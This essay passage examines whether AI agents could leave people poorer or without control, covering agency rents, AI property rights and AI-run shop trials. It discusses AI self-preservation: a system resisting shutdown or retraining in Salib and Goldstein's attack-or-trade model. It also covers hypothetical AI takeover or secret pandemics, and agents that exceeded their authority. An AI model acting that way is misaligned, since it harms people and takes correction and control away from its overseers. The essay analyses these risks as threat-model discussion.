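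The example also assumes that AI systems can own wealth. At present they cannot, and every company ultimately belongs to people or to institutions that people run. If an AI-run company reinvests all its profits, its shareholders own the wealth in the growing half of the table and get richer at 15 per cent a year. They lose only if, like the landowner with his steward, they cannot make the company pay out or follow instructions. Otherwise, people's share of wealth would fall as it does in the example only if the law allowed AI systems to own property.

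### Are cleverer agents worse?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks Christiano's fear conflicts with what economists know about agents. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), he explains that agents can earn "agency rents", extra gains they get because the people they act for cannot see everything they know and do. He expects these rents to grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If a steward takes 10 of the 100 that an estate produces, the owner keeps 90. If a cleverer steward raises production to 1,000 and takes 100, the owner keeps 900. The owner would be worse off than before only if the new steward took more than 910.

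Economists have found that agents cause more trouble when they can hide what they do, when luck affects the results, when they are hard to replace, and when they can easily coordinate. Economists have not found that more intelligent agents cause more trouble. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still predict modest losses. Hanson gives the example of a rich twelve-year-old who needs someone to manage her fortune, and doubts that she would do better with less intelligent advisers.

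His example is reassuring as long as the law protects the child. Stuart Armstrong's reply, *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019), gives the example of advisers who depose their rulers, a kind of betrayal that economic models rarely include. A comment on it points out that the useful comparison is whether advisers depose child rulers more often than adult ones. A child ruler may also have to rely much more on her advisers if a neighbouring ruler gets cleverer ones first, because she can no longer compete using plans she understands.

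Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed this literature and consulted economists in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* (2020). They conclude that the literature neither refutes nor confirms Christiano's scenario. Most of the models assume that courts can enforce contracts, and they cover how much an agent gains but not what it does with the gains later. Christiano told them that ordinary rents are enough for his scenario if AI systems accumulate them.

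Hanson accepts that AI systems might save their earnings and eventually control most capital, but he regards this as an older, separate concern. He and Christiano therefore disagree mainly about whether people would become poorer, and much less about whether people's share of influence could shrink.

### Retiring among robots

Hanson makes a more hopeful argument, based on law, in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He compares living among robots far more capable than people to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have no skills to sell, so they look for low prices and neighbours who respect their property, and they don't need to share those neighbours' values. Hanson argues that if the robots settled their own disputes under the same law that applied to people, people could live comfortably on their "retirement income".

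*Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes the obvious danger that a powerful AI system would take people's property whenever it could gain more from using the property than it would lose by taking it. A shared law would increase that loss, because any robot that saw others rob people might suspect it was next, and trade among the robots would suffer.

But a legal system can survive the seizure of one group's property and go on protecting everyone else's. When Edward I expelled the Jews from England in 1290, the Crown took over debts that Christians owed them, and English property law survived. AI systems could easily tell people's property from their own. Human owners would be safer if their claims were thoroughly mixed with those of AI systems, for instance if both held the same kind of shares in the same companies, so that nobody could cancel the human claims without damaging the rest.

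Even if the law held, it would protect people's income better than their control. Hanson promises people only a "comfortable if not central place."

Competition between AI systems might better protect owners' control, because an owner could use one system to check another. If three auditors each miss a tenth of all frauds and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one fraud in a thousand, but three copies of one model with the same blind spot will still miss one in ten. Copies might also coordinate against the owner more easily, a condition that economists associate with agents who serve their employers badly. But competition can weaken control, as in Critch's story, where people give up oversight because companies compete. Owners gain from competition between systems only if they can tell which system serves them better and can switch easily.

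### Giving AI systems rights

Some writers argue that people would be safer if AI systems could own things. Salib and Goldstein (2026) make the fullest case in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They would let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damage, as companies already can. *The case for AI property rights* also favours including AI systems in existing property law, arguing that every successful complex economy relies on secure property.

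Salib and Goldstein start with a company that owns an AI system whose goals overlap 40 per cent with the company's. The company would rather have a system whose goals overlap 80 per cent, so it wants to switch the first one off or retrain it. Either would prevent the system from achieving its current goals, so it has a reason to resist. That gives people a stronger reason to act first. The table shows the payoffs they assume.

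| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. A treaty would not help, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it. Courts can enforce small bargains, however, such as computing time in exchange for a new vaccine. If each side gains 3 from every exchange, then after 1,667 exchanges both have earned more than the 5,000 they could get by attacking.

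This conclusion is fragile because it depends on how much the two sides value later gains. Salib and Goldstein write that less patient sides would generally just need more exchanges. But if each side values a gain one exchange later at a fraction *d* of a gain now, endless trade is worth 3 / (1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, each side can discount the future by up to about 20 per cent a year and still prefer trade. With one a month, the limit is about 0.7 per cent, and a less patient side would attack however long the trade could last. The model also keeps the prize for attacking at 5,000, although people who had grown rich from trade would have more to lose.

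Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that trust is a further problem. Even when trade has the highest payoff, a side that expects an attack should still attack, because it then gets 1,000 instead of zero. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting rights would signal peaceful intentions.

Peace would not guarantee people much power either. In another of their examples, each side has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, so each expects 40 per cent from fighting and should accept any deal that offers more. If AI systems were instead 95 per cent certain to win and the war would destroy only 1 per cent, people could expect about 5 per cent from fighting, and the best deal they could hope for would leave them with 6 per cent.

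Salib and Goldstein concede that their proposal to give AI systems legal rights fails if people have nothing left to trade, or if AI systems could win a war with almost no losses. They expect comparative advantage to keep trade worthwhile for a long time, though it does not guarantee that people's work will earn them a living. They would also attach duties to the rights, so that an AI system that used its wealth to become more dangerous to people would lose legal protection. They warn against letting AI systems copy themselves without oversight, because the copies could soon outnumber people and act together.

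Matthew Barnett supports the idea in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, mainly because an AI system with no lawful way to pursue its goals has a reason to hide them. He imagines a system of roughly human ability that wants only to make paperclips. If it stole, people might shut it down, so it would get more paperclips by earning money and buying them. Barnett would still keep some controls on AI systems.

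A commenter replies that this is like giving burglars money so they won't break in. Whatever the law forbids, a system that would gain from doing it has a reason to look for a way. An AI system that owned property might still profit from secretly starting a pandemic, even with a 40 per cent chance of getting caught. Barnett answers that differing goals do not by themselves cause conflict, since people with very different goals mostly live in peace under laws that reward cooperation. This is a good answer for systems that the police can catch, but those systems are the least likely to take control.

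Rights would also change the example of owners who spend and machines that reinvest, because AI systems could then legally own the faster-growing half of the wealth, which they cannot do now. The proposal might make a violent loss of control less likely but a peaceful one more likely. A comment on *Beyond Control*, another essay in favour of AI rights, raises the possibility that voters would pass a law to confiscate the machines' wealth. If voters could do this, AI systems would have little reason to trust their rights, but if they could not, people would have given up one of their last means of reversing the change.

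It is also unclear who would build AI systems with rights. In episode 44 of AXRP (2025), Salib discusses whether a company could profit from them, since a system that can own property might keep what it earns.

### What trials and company figures show

AI systems have already run small businesses. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let a Claude model run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people filled the shelves. The shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let staff talk it into discounts, and passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost about $15.

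Anthropic reported in December 2025 that newer models with better tools had mostly stopped losing money. The same month, Wall Street Journal journalists persuaded the AI system running a similar machine in their newsroom to give its stock away, partly by showing it forged board documents. The business lost more than $1,000. In this case control passed to other people, because the AI system could not tell who was entitled to give it orders.

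These trials show that AI systems can make everyday business decisions and improved within a year. They provide little evidence about whether owners could lose control, because these owners had none of the landowner's difficulties. Anyone could see whether the shop was making money, and closing it would have cost almost nothing.

Research at AI companies is a closer parallel, since the work is valuable and hard to judge. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. According to Help Net Security, people still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues reported giving Claude agents two unpublished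 research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

Unlike the landowner, experts could therefore still tell good work from bad in those two cases. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also disclosed cases in which agents exceeded the authority people had given them.

The share of work that AI leads measures how much people have delegated, but a company can delegate a great deal and still be able to take the work back. To check whether it can, the company could record how often its reviewers overrule the AI system and turn out to be right, and how much research it loses in a month without the system.
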